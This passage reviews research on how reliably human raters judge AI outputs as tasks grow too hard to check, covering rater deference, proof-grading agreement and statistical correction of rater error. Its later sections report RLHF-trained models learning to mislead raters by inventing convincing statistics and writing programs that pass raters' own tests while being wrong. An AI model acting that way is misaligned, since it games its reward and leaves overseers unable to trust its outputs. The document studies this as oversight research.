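If error is symmetric and the AI is wrong less often than a rater would be, the rater will make fewer mistakes by approving everything than by checking. Deferring is then sensible for a rater who only wants to be right, so paying raters for accuracy can encourage it.

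Real raters defer to AI models a great deal, though not completely. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues report two experiments on people judging answers from an AI model that they knew to be right most of the time. In the first, 192 people each got four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with an AI model and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

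Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. If they had always adopted the model's answer, they would have scored 75%.

Total accuracy understates how well the participants did, though. They still answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, so their false-approval rate was about 63%. Combined with their 71% total accuracy, this implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. The first row of the table shows what would have happened if participants had approved the model's answer only when it matched their own first answer, assuming their first answers were 55% accurate throughout.

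| | a | r | Wrong verdicts | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with first answer | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0.1 |
| Judge after the conversation | 63% | 18% | 29% | 0.2 |
| Always adopt the model's answer | 100% | 0% | 25% | 0 |

The conversation reduced false rejection and increased false approval, as deference would, and made the verdicts somewhat more informative. Adopting the model's answers is therefore the better way to get right answers, but the participants' verdicts are more useful for learning how often the model is right.

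An informativeness of 0.2 may still be too high. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model contradicted its original answer by arguing for the right one during the conversation. If it had kept defending its original answer and persuaded those participants, false approval would have been about 73% and informativeness about 0.1. Most of the other successes also depended on participants noticing that the model contradicted itself or combining its replies to different questions, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this may not work on a more consistent model.

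How the material is presented to raters also matters. The half of participants who first read AI-written arguments for both options did better on questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers found no overall improvement in accuracy.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Research tended to make people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and this was also true of those who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

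Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw the AI's answer without the suggestions. Two of the ten did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The sample is small, but the wider spread is what one would expect if seeing the AI's answer pulls everyone towards the AI's own accuracy. This pull would also make raters' mistakes overlap, so a majority vote would correct fewer of them.

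Neither experiment varied difficulty, but a reanalysis of an earlier study suggests how deference could depend on it. In that study, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an AI model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that people did well by answering the questions they knew and deferring on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so raters' accuracy on easier tasks may depend on an advantage they lose on harder ones.

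### Agreement between people who grade proofs

For AI-written proofs, researchers have mostly measured how often judges agree, not how often they are right. In the Open Proof Corpus, pairs of judges agreed on 90.4% of competition proofs. When two judges disagree about a proof's correctness, one of them is wrong, so the 9.6% disagreement implies an average error rate of at least 4.8%. Dekoninck and colleagues assumed independent errors and estimated a rate of 5%, almost the lowest their data allow. The agreement rate sets no useful upper limit on error, because judges who agree can both be wrong.

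The proofs that are hardest to judge are also underrepresented. Judges could decline to grade a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted, and the organisers gave undergraduate-level problems only to qualified judges. About 84% of the problems were at high-school level. After the first several hundred proofs, most judges had an AI-written summary of possible flaws, which they said helped them find errors. The agreement rate therefore describes judges whose expertise suited the problems, often with AI help, on proofs they were willing to grade.

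*IMProofBench* tested agreement on research-level mathematics by having several people grade solutions to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades on a scale from 0 to 3. Graders gave exactly the same score in 56.2% of the pairs and came within one point in 89.6%. Two people are less likely to match on a four-point scale than on a yes-or-no question, so the drop from 90% to 56% should not be read as growing error.

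The graders' answers to simpler questions are more revealing. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. If each question about logic has a right answer, the average grader was wrong or undecided on at least 17% of them. This is worrying because judging a proof mostly means judging its logic, although some of the disagreement may be about how serious a fault has to be to count.

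The causes of disagreement also differed between the two projects. Competition judges mostly missed flaws, which leads to false approval. On research problems, the second grader sometimes didn't know a cited theorem, which leads to false rejection. This suggests that r may grow as mathematics becomes more specialised. However, the main graders in IMProofBench had written the problems, so they would presumably make that mistake less often.

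A judge can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that oversight studies have mostly checked whether judges reject flawed solutions, and much less often whether they identify the actual flaw. They assembled five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, in which experts marked solutions as correct or explained what was wrong. Experts did better than the best AI models of the time on some of the tasks.

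Knowing why a rater rejects arguments could help predict how the rater's error will change. Suppose a rater finds the real flaw in half of all wrong arguments and, out of general suspicion, rejects 30% of everything else. The rater then accepts 35% of wrong arguments (a) and rejects 30% of right ones (r). If the arguments become too hard for the rater to find any real flaws, but the suspicion stays the same, a doubles to 70% and r stays at 30%. The lab could tell which rejections it could still count on from the rater's notes on the flaws, but not from the verdicts alone.

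Recchia and colleagues call it only a plausible hypothesis that people find solutions harder to check as problems get harder. Their caution seems about right, because little of the evidence comes from people checking solutions at several known difficulties.

### Hard to produce but easy to check

A recent result in mathematics shows why a problem's difficulty can be a poor guide to how hard its solution is to judge. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point in a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. According to the conjecture, such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

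In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that came out of work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Terence Tao notes that it is extremely quick to verify. One calculates the determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and then checks that the formulas map the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so the conjecture is false.

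Finding the formulas was much harder than checking them. More than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, and Tao thinks it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found them. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the example with the proof checker Isabelle on the day of the announcement, and other people posted computer checks the same day.

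Explaining why the counterexample works is also harder than checking it. Tao's account takes many steps of algebra, and he admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one of the key coincidences. But people can see that the conjecture is false without understanding the explanation. If the conjecture had been true, settling it would have required a proof that might have taken experts months to check.

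The anagrams in Zhou and colleagues' study are also hard to solve but easy to check. They estimated that 97% of people would fail to unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone can check the answer "acknowledgements" by comparing letters. On their scale, this anagram is among the hardest tasks, although its answer is among the easiest to judge. So when people's error doesn't rise along such a scale, that may be because the scale measures how hard tasks are to solve rather than how hard their answers are to check.

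A solution can also be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. Anyone with an answer key can check the final answer to a competition problem in seconds, but judging the proof takes much longer. When Dekoninck and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it came with a valid proof, OpenAI's o3 saw its score fall by almost 30%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8%. A rater who treated a correct final answer as a sign of a valid proof would wrongly approve far more proofs from o3 than from Gemini, even on the same problems.

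Mixing these kinds of output can make error seem to fall with difficulty. Suppose raters are wrong about 10% of competition proofs, 20% of long proofs on open problems and 1% of explicit examples such as the Jacobian one. If explicit examples make up 60% of the outputs on open problems, the average error on those outputs is 8.6%, lower than on competition proofs, even though raters are wrong twice as often about the long proofs. If most of the lab's trusted answers were for explicit examples, which are the easiest to check, the lab would underestimate the error on long proofs even more.

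## Assuming that the way raters judge stays the same

Average error can change with difficulty just because the mix of outputs changes, as it did when explicit examples made up much of the work on open problems. The invariant-mechanism assumption is that raters apply the same rule at every difficulty, so their error rates change only because harder tasks produce different outputs.

### A fixed rule and a changing mix

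A rater's judging rule is the probability that the rater approves an output, given whether the output is right and which cues it has. A causal diagram makes the assumption precise, with each arrow meaning that one thing directly influences another.

```
difficulty ──→ truth ──→ verdict
     │           ↓          ↑
     └───────→ cues ────────┘
```

Here "truth" means whether the output is right. Difficulty affects how often a system is right and what its outputs look like, and right outputs can look different from wrong ones. The assumption is that no arrow runs directly from difficulty to verdict. So once we know whether an argument is right and how it is worded, also knowing that it concerns an open problem doesn't help us predict how raters will judge it.

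Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, use much the same diagram for photographs of house numbers, where both the true number and the picture affect the annotator's label. Since the annotator's rule generally can't be inferred from noisy labels alone, they look for extra information in the pictures. A lab with a trusted subset can measure the rule directly, at least on easy tasks.

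Suppose confident wording is the only cue, and raters approve 10% of wrong arguments in plain wording and 50% of wrong arguments in confident wording. The false-approval rate then depends on how many of the wrong arguments are confident:

| | Wrong arguments with confident wording | False approval (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 20% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18% |
| Hard tasks | 80% | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42% |

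False approval more than doubles, although no rater has changed how they judge.

People seem to respond to this cue. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) prompted AI models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors crowdworkers found with those the researchers found. The more assertive an output was, the less likely crowdworkers were to notice its factual errors. Complex writing had a similar but weaker effect. This is evidence that wording affects verdicts, but not that it affects them equally on easy and hard tasks.

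A fixed rule gives constant error only if the cues have no effect or if right and wrong outputs each keep the same mix of cues at every difficulty. Error could also stay constant while the rule changed, if the changes happened to cancel out, so neither assumption implies the other.

### Correcting within each cue

A lab that accepts the assumption can correct the verdicts separately for each kind of wording. Suppose raters approve 80% of the confidently worded arguments on hard tasks. Among trusted arguments with confident wording, they approved 50% of the wrong ones and rejected 5% of the right ones. The basic equation gives

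q = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.05) = 0.67.

The lab then does the same for plain wording and adds up the results. In this batch of 700 hard arguments, raters are also assumed to reject 20% of right arguments in plain wording:

| Wording | Arguments | a | r | Approval rate | Corrected q | Right arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 600 | 50% | 5% | 80% | 67% | 400 |
| Plain | 100 | 10% | 20% | 45% | 50% | 50 |
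| All | 700 | | | 75% | 64% | 450 |

Of the 250 wrong arguments, 200 are confident, which is the 80% in the example above. If 20% of the right arguments on easy tasks are confident, the false rejection rate is 17% on easy tasks and 7% in this batch. False rejection has fallen while false acceptance has risen, so the constant-error and growing-error assumptions are both false for these raters. A lab that applied the overall rates from easy tasks, a = 18% and r = 17%, would conclude that 88% of the batch was right, when the true share is 64%.

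Researchers in medicine and social science have the same problem when they apply a finding from one population to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a finding *transportable* if researchers can compute it for the new population from the old study and whatever they can observe in the new one. They complain that researchers prefer to publish lists of threats to generalisation and leave their own assumptions unstated. They ask instead for "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which the transfer is valid.

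In Pearl and Bareinboim's simplest example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the effect in New York is the average of the Los Angeles effects, weighted by the share of New Yorkers at each age. Pearl and Bareinboim add an extra arrow to the causal diagram for each part of the system that may differ between the two populations. In the diagram above, these are the arrows from difficulty.

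Another of their examples has the same structure as the rating problem. A drug affects heart disease partly by changing cholesterol, and it changes cholesterol differently in a new population. Replacing the drug with truth, cholesterol with cues and heart disease with the verdict gives

a on hard tasks = sum over cues of (a for that cue on easy tasks) × (share of wrong hard outputs with that cue).

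This is the sum that produced 42%. However, the lab can't work out the weights in advance because it doesn't know which hard arguments are wrong, whereas medical researchers know who took the drug in the new population. Correcting within each cue doesn't require the weights, because the lab only has to see which arguments are confident.

The method also works when a system learns to exploit a known cue. If training for approval leads a system to word everything confidently, nearly all of its arguments move into the confident group, but raters' error rates within that group stay the same, so the lab's correction still works. The correction fails if the system instead learns to sway raters in a way the lab hasn't recorded.

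### What has to be true

The correction rests on four premises:

- The lab records every cue that affects verdicts and whose mix changes with difficulty.
- Raters apply the same rule on both sides of the verification limit.
- Every cue value on the hard tasks also occurs in the trusted subset, among both right and wrong outputs.
- Verdicts are informative for each cue value, so that a + r is below 1.

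The second premise would fail if, for example, raters began to defer to a system because of its good record. The other three can fail even if raters keep judging the same way.

Recording every relevant cue makes it harder for the trusted subset to cover every combination of cue values. Ten yes-or-no cues have 1,024 combinations. To measure both error rates from 100 right and 100 wrong arguments in each combination, the lab would need 204,800 trusted arguments, even if they were spread evenly. It could use fewer by assuming that the cues act separately, so that confident wording raises the false approval rate by the same amount in long and short arguments, but this is a further assumption about the raters.

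The lab could even record difficulty itself as a cue. The rule would then be the same everywhere by definition, since any change with difficulty would be part of the rule. But the trusted subset would contain no hard arguments, so the lab would learn nothing about how raters judge them. The assumption is useful only if a fairly short list of cues, chosen in advance, explains how raters err.

Even one cue can leave a lab short of data. If only 20% of wrong trusted arguments have confident wording, the lab needs 500 wrong trusted arguments to get 100 confident ones. With those 100, the measured false-approval rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. At the ends of that range, the corrected q is 57% or 73% instead of 67%.

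The premise about informative verdicts can fail while all the others hold. Suppose the earlier raters, who guess when they can't follow an argument, tell the lab which arguments they followed. Their rule for judging is the same at every difficulty, and the lab can measure it exactly. But if they can follow only 20% of the arguments on open problems, their verdicts on the other 80% contain no information. If 60% of the arguments they followed are right, the share of right arguments in the whole batch could be anywhere from 12% to 92%. The lab would have no evidence for assuming that the arguments nobody followed are right just as often.

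### Cues that nobody records

A recorded feature that seems to cause a verdict may only accompany the cause. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with a variation on the trial in Los Angeles. Suppose age determines how people respond to the treatment, but researchers record only the participants' language skills, which tend to improve with age. If New Yorkers acquire these skills younger, they will tend to be younger than Los Angeles residents with the same skills, so they will respond differently. The effect at each skill level then differs between the two cities, although the effect at each age is the same.

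Confident wording could mislead a lab in the same way. Suppose raters respond to how well a flaw is hidden, and not to the wording. They approve 80% of wrong arguments with a hidden flaw and 20% of those with a visible one. On easy tasks, half of the confidently worded wrong arguments have a hidden flaw, so raters approve 50% of them, which is the rate the lab measures. If 90% have a hidden flaw on hard tasks, false approval rises to 74%. If raters approve 80% of all confident arguments on hard tasks, as before, the true q for those arguments is (0.8 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74 − 0.05), or 29%. The lab would still estimate 67%, because it uses the 50% rate from easy tasks.

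When the outputs are proofs, the most serious objection to the assumption is that harder problems leave much more room to hide flaws. Raters can't see directly whether a proof is right and can only read it and look for flaws. The arrow from truth to verdict therefore represents their success in finding flaws, which depends on how well the flaws are hidden. A lab can't solve this by recording how well each flaw is hidden, because someone would first have to find the flaw, and nobody can reliably do that past the verification limit.

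More data wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake either. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same observations can fit two causal diagrams that call for different corrections. They conclude that whether a finding is transportable depends on causes and not just statistics, so someone has to supply knowledge about the mechanism from outside the data.

A lab with partial knowledge can still work out a range for q. If it knows the two approval rates but not how many flaws are hidden, false approval among confident arguments can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and q anywhere from 80% down to zero. If the lab also assumes that hidden flaws are at least as common on hard tasks as on easy ones, false approval is at least 50%, and the earlier estimate of 67% becomes the maximum for q. This maximum helps with safety because it limits how good a bad system can appear.

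*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) develops general methods for questions of this kind, such as how badly a classifier could perform in a new setting when only some mechanisms carry over. It also warns that a classifier with the lowest error in its training settings can have arbitrarily high error in a new one.

Another problem arises when the people who judge outputs also choose the tasks. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that users of AI models often write the prompts and rate the responses themselves. A specialist might pose hard problems and judge the answers strictly, while a student poses easier ones and judges leniently. If the specialist's problems also draw more technical answers, the specialist's strictness will look like an effect of technical wording. A lab that employs its raters can easily avoid this by assigning arguments to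 them at random, but that is hard to do when the data come from ordinary users.

Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* that invariance alone can't identify hidden causes, since many sets of features fit equally well. Searching for features for which the rule looks the same in many settings therefore can't be relied on to find the relevant cues automatically. The paper adds that this doesn't matter if the goal is only to make predictions that hold up in new settings, so a lab that wants to predict verdicts might not need to name the cues. But the result about predictions assumes settings that vary every hidden cause as widely as one likes, and easy tasks don't vary much in how well a flaw can be hidden.

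### Outputs unlike any in the trusted subset

Even if raters have a fixed rule and the lab knows every cue, the trusted subset shows how the rule works only for the range of cue values it contains, called its *support*. If no trusted argument is longer than 20 pages, the lab has never measured how raters respond to an 80-page one.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, study a quantity that depends on its causes through a fixed function. They prove results about when the function learned from one set of data will predict well after the causes change. Here the causes are the truth and the cues, and the function gives the approval rate. If the new values of the causes lie within the support of the original data, and those data determine the function there, the learned function will still predict well, however much the proportions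 of those values change.

Assuming that raters judge the same way isn't enough to predict their judgments outside the support of the existing data. If the function describing their judgments could be any continuous curve, then for every prediction method, some curve fits the existing data perfectly but makes the method's predictions arbitrarily wrong. Approval rates lie between 0% and 100%, which limits the error, but an estimate can still be off by most of that range. The same problem arises with categories, such as a field of mathematics that appears only in open problems.

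To go further, the lab has to restrict the shape of the function. Christiansen and colleagues show that the data are enough if the values inside the support determine the whole function. This is true, for example, of a weighted sum of known functions or a smooth curve that becomes a straight line at the edge of the data. If the lab assumes only a maximum slope, the predictions are approximately right, but the bound on the extra error grows with the distance from the support. At large distances, it grows at least as fast as the square of the distance. They conclude that this is reasonable only for values near the support.

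Besides specific formulas and general shapes, Pfister and Bühlmann list a third kind of assumption that permits extrapolation, based on knowledge of the underlying mechanism. The invariant-mechanism assumption is a weak example of this kind, because nobody has a formula for how raters judge. Physicists can use a laboratory measurement of gravity to plan a rocket launch because their theory supplies a formula as well as a constant. A closer comparison is another of their examples, in which doctors have tested a drug on adults and want to know how it will affect infants.

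Their own proposal is to assume that a curve is never steeper or shallower outside the support than it is somewhere inside. Suppose false approval is 30% for arguments of 20 pages, the longest in the trusted subset, and each extra page up to that point added between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. If false rejection stays at 10% and raters approve 70% of the longer arguments, the results are as follows:

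| Length | False approval (a) | q |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pages | 30% | 67% |
| 30 pages | 35% to 45% | 56% to 64% |
| 40 pages | 40% to 60% | 33% to 60% |

At 30 pages the lab can still say that most of the arguments are right. At 40 pages it can't.

Pfister and Bühlmann also note that many flexible methods extrapolate in a particular way that goes unstated. Tree ensembles, a common prediction tool, predict the same value everywhere past the edge of the data. A lab that used one to estimate false approval by length would assume the same error rate for every argument longer than 20 pages, perhaps without noticing.

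Not every unfamiliar feature is a problem. In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the factors that produce an image into those that determine its label and those that don't. They require the first group to stay within the support of the training data and allow only the second to move outside it. A model whose training images show cows only in pastures can then, in principle, recognise a cow on the moon, because the cow itself resembles those in the training images.

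Kong and colleagues prove that if the second part changes only a limited area of the image, such as the background, recognition remains possible however far the second part moves from the support. If it can change every pixel, as a new camera angle does, recognition is possible only when the change is moderate and the categories are distinct enough, since the back view of a cat, for example, could be confused with another animal.

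For raters, the label to predict is their verdict. A proof that introduces a new object but reasons about it with ordinary algebra may be like the cow on the moon, since raters can check each step in the usual way. A proof in an unfamiliar theory is more like a strange camera angle, because the unfamiliarity affects every line. It probably also fails the more basic requirement that the unfamiliar part not affect the verdict, since raters who don't know a theory are likely to judge proofs in it differently for that reason.

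Labs can widen the support in some directions. Christiansen and colleagues view *data augmentation*, which means adding altered copies of training examples, as a way to do this. A lab could have an AI system rewrite wrong competition proofs in the confident style it uses for open problems, and measure how often raters approve them. The prompts in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* show that this is practical for tone and complexity. The lab could also pad short proofs. But it can't give a competition proof a flaw that only deep knowledge of some new theory would expose, at least not without turning the proof into one of the hard cases.

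### Learning when a weak labeller is right

Experiments with AI models give some idea of how well a learned pattern of errors carries over to harder tasks. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained larger models, the students, on labels from a small model, the teacher. They used tasks with known answers to train a separate small network, the *trust function*, to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether the teacher's answers were correct. They then applied the trust function to new tasks without further training, and trained the students on the answers with the highest scores.

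The table shows how well the scores carried over. An AUC of 0.5 again means guessing. *Purity* is the share of the kept answers that were correct.

| Trained on | Applied to | AUC | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | Other multiple-choice questions | 0.92 | 98% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | Harder mathematics problems (Omni-MATH) | 0.81 to 0.83 | 68% to 73% |
| Chess puzzles | Multiple-choice questions | 0.56 | Not reported |

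The multiple-choice results are for a Qwen3 teacher with 0.6 billion parameters, and the mathematics results are for three larger Qwen3 teachers. The trust function still worked on harder mathematics, though about three in ten of the answers it kept were wrong. It was almost useless when transferred from chess to multiple-choice questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that what it learns depends partly on the task's format.

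The students did better than expected from the purity figures. On problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition, they improved 89% to 92% as much as students trained on true answers. However, students trained on the teacher's unfiltered answers improved 73% to 85% as much. The trust function added 6 to 20 percentage points. Much of the success therefore came from the students' ability to learn from poor labels.

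The scores themselves matter more for estimating q. On the harder mathematics, they differed from the actual share of correct answers by 8 to 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 3 points on the knowledge questions. A lab that used them to report how often its system was right could be off by a similar amount.

Part of the decline may come from a change in q, the share of right answers, rather than from how the teacher errs. A trust function estimates the chance that a label is correct, which depends on both q and the labeller, as does the share of approved arguments that are right. The invariant-mechanism assumption concerns the chance of each verdict given the truth and the cues, which can stay fixed when q changes. A lab would do better to transfer those chances to the new task and then solve for q.

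Filtering also leaves the hardest tasks mostly unlabelled, and those are the tasks of interest. In chess, where every puzzle has a difficulty rating, the trust function favoured easier puzzles, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mathematics. Favouring easier tasks can still help a student learn. They also describe a way to choose a cut-off that keeps the share of wrong labels below a target, but the method needs some true answers from the new tasks, which don't exist past the verification limit.

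All the teachers were models, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. Nobody can read a human rater's internal activity as they can a model's, so a lab would have to rely on outward signs, such as how long a rater took or how sure they felt. These could be less informative.

### When a distracting feature is stronger than the truth

Another set of experiments shows what can happen when hard tasks contain a cue that the easy ones lack. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting accurate judgments from a language model without true labels for the task at hand. One was to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, on easy statements with known answers, which compared the sizes of two numbers. They then used the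 probe to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. Other methods used no true labels at all.

Canavan and colleagues used problems that each came with one correct and one incorrect solution. They picked one of the two at random and gave it a feature unrelated to correctness. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with that solution. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the solution had extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was in a different tense. They suggest that the methods pick up whichever feature stands out most to the model, and that agreement stands out more than punctuation or tense.

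The same pattern appeared in text that people had written. One dataset contained political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, almost every method, including the probe trained on easy statements, gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes. On comments from a news site, most methods tracked toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

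The support condition offers one explanation for the probe's failures. The training data compared numbers without including anyone's opinion, so the probe could not learn from it to distinguish agreement from truth. Adding both true and false statements that a character agreed with might have helped. But a lab can do this only for distractions it has thought of, and a capable AI system may find others.

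Easy labels did help with one task. Canavan and colleagues had the methods separate safe computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe. With the larger of two models, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUC of 0.87, while no other method without true labels for the task exceeded 0.75. The probe had an advantage because it didn't learn from the lopsided examples. With the smaller model, it reached only 0.67.

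Combining easy labels with methods that need no labels made the results only somewhat more robust. The models date from 2024, and Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so newer systems and other methods may do better. They could find the failures because they had the true answers. They warn that on tasks nobody can check, a method could fail in the same way without anyone noticing until the consequences were severe.

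## Reasons human judgement may change for superhuman outputs

A lab that measures raters' judging rule on competition proofs and applies it to open problems assumes that raters use the same rule for both, which may be false. People may stop checking when the work is too hard for them, and systems trained on human verdicts may learn to produce outputs that people wrongly approve. It may also be impossible to tell from easy tasks which rule raters follow, or even what they are trying to judge.

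### From checking to judging by appearance

A rater checks a proof by going through the steps and looking for one that fails. A rater who can't follow the steps still has to give a verdict, and can only go by how polished the writing is, whether the cited theorems exist, or how good the system's track record is.

Suppose raters who judge by appearance approve 80% of polished arguments and 30% of rough ones, whether or not the arguments are right. On competition problems, 75% of right arguments are polished, compared with 25% of wrong ones. The raters then approve 67.5% of right arguments and 42.5% of wrong ones, so informativeness is 0.25. Their verdicts are useful only because right arguments are polished more often than wrong ones. If an AI system polishes everything it writes about open problems, the raters approve 80% of both right and wrong arguments, and informativeness drops to zero.

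In an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program was correct, and they could run it on their own test inputs. They could often find the mistake by reading the code if it was clearly structured, but they relied on tests when it had confusing nested loops. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

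The tests raters wrote were a poor substitute for understanding the code. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest official tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49).

The switch may itself be part of a fixed rule, under which raters check what they can follow and otherwise go by appearance. Hard tasks only make them go by appearance more often. A lab can measure how raters judge by appearance if something also makes them do it on easy tasks, as time pressure should. If a competition proof takes half an hour to check and raters get three minutes, most of them will have to go by appearance, and the lab can compare their verdicts with the trusted answer.

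This is a good reply, but time pressure is an imperfect stand-in for difficulty. Suppose each wrong argument has one flaw, and raters approve an argument if they find nothing wrong. A rushed rater who checks a random half of the steps finds half of the flaws. A rater who finds the argument too hard also checks half of the steps, but only the easy ones. If 90% of the flaws are in the hard steps, that rater finds only 10% of them. The rushed rater therefore approves 50% of the wrong arguments, and the other rater approves 90%. The First Proof referees complained that AI systems gloss over the hardest steps, which suggests that the difference could be large in practice.

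Even a perfect stand-in would not make the raters' verdicts useful. The lab would know exactly how raters judge arguments they can't follow, but it would also know that their verdicts contain no information beyond how polished the arguments are, which it could have recorded without raters.

### Outputs selected for the rater's mistakes

Raters' error rates can also rise sharply while every rater keeps to the same rule. Suppose 10% of a system's wrong arguments have a hidden flaw, and raters approve 80% of these and 10% of the other wrong arguments. A rater then approves 17% of all the wrong arguments. If the lab keeps only the arguments that one rater approved, 47% of the remaining wrong ones have a hidden flaw, and a second rater approves 43% of the remaining wrong ones. If the lab then keeps only the arguments that both raters approved, a third rater approves 71% of the wrong ones that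 are left.

Training on ratings selects much more thoroughly than this, because the system learns to produce more of whatever raters approved of. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a *reward model* to predict human ratings and then train the AI system to get high scores from the reward model.

Wen and colleagues measured the effect on people. Besides the programming task, they had a system read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. They tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and one on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, as a simple stand-in for human ratings.

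Human raters then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 problems per task, without knowing which were which. Ten students judged the programs. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers, and they could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | False approval before | False approval after | All errors before | All errors after |
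|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training hardly changed how often the systems were right, but raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the systems' outputs after training. The false-approval rates cover only problems that the system got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain their rise.

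The raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they would have done better to reverse all their verdicts. If about half of the answers were right, the error rate is the average of the false approval rate, a, and the false rejection rate, r, so informativeness, 1 − a − r, fell from 0.14 to −0.17. A negative value means the raters were more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one. Part of this may come from the scoring, because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection.

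The trained systems invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued consistently for a wrong answer, while the untrained ones sometimes switched between answers. One incorrect program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 27% of the official ones. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained system (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so a lab checking for a drop in effort would not have found one.

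Wen and colleagues also trained systems directly on true correctness. These systems became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### What survives the critique

In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the paper's code and found that the reward was more flawed than the paper had described. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models did not receive the passages at all. A system trained this way can learn little except how to sound right, because it can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the system chose the same answer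 letter about 98% of the time.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the question-answering task that used the general reward model. They used a newer system that could read whole passages, gave the passages to the reward model too, and let the system reason in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on something else in the setup.

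Wen and colleagues said the missing information was deliberate, since real raters also lack the time and information to check everything. But the paper hadn't mentioned this and had presented the setup as standard practice.

Chandna and colleagues applied the repair in only one of the three settings. It wasn't the setting in which error rose to 58.5%, although the reward model in that setting also lacked the passages. The repair involved no human raters. The repaired system was still wrong 28% of the time, and Chandna and colleagues didn't test how often people would have believed those wrong answers.

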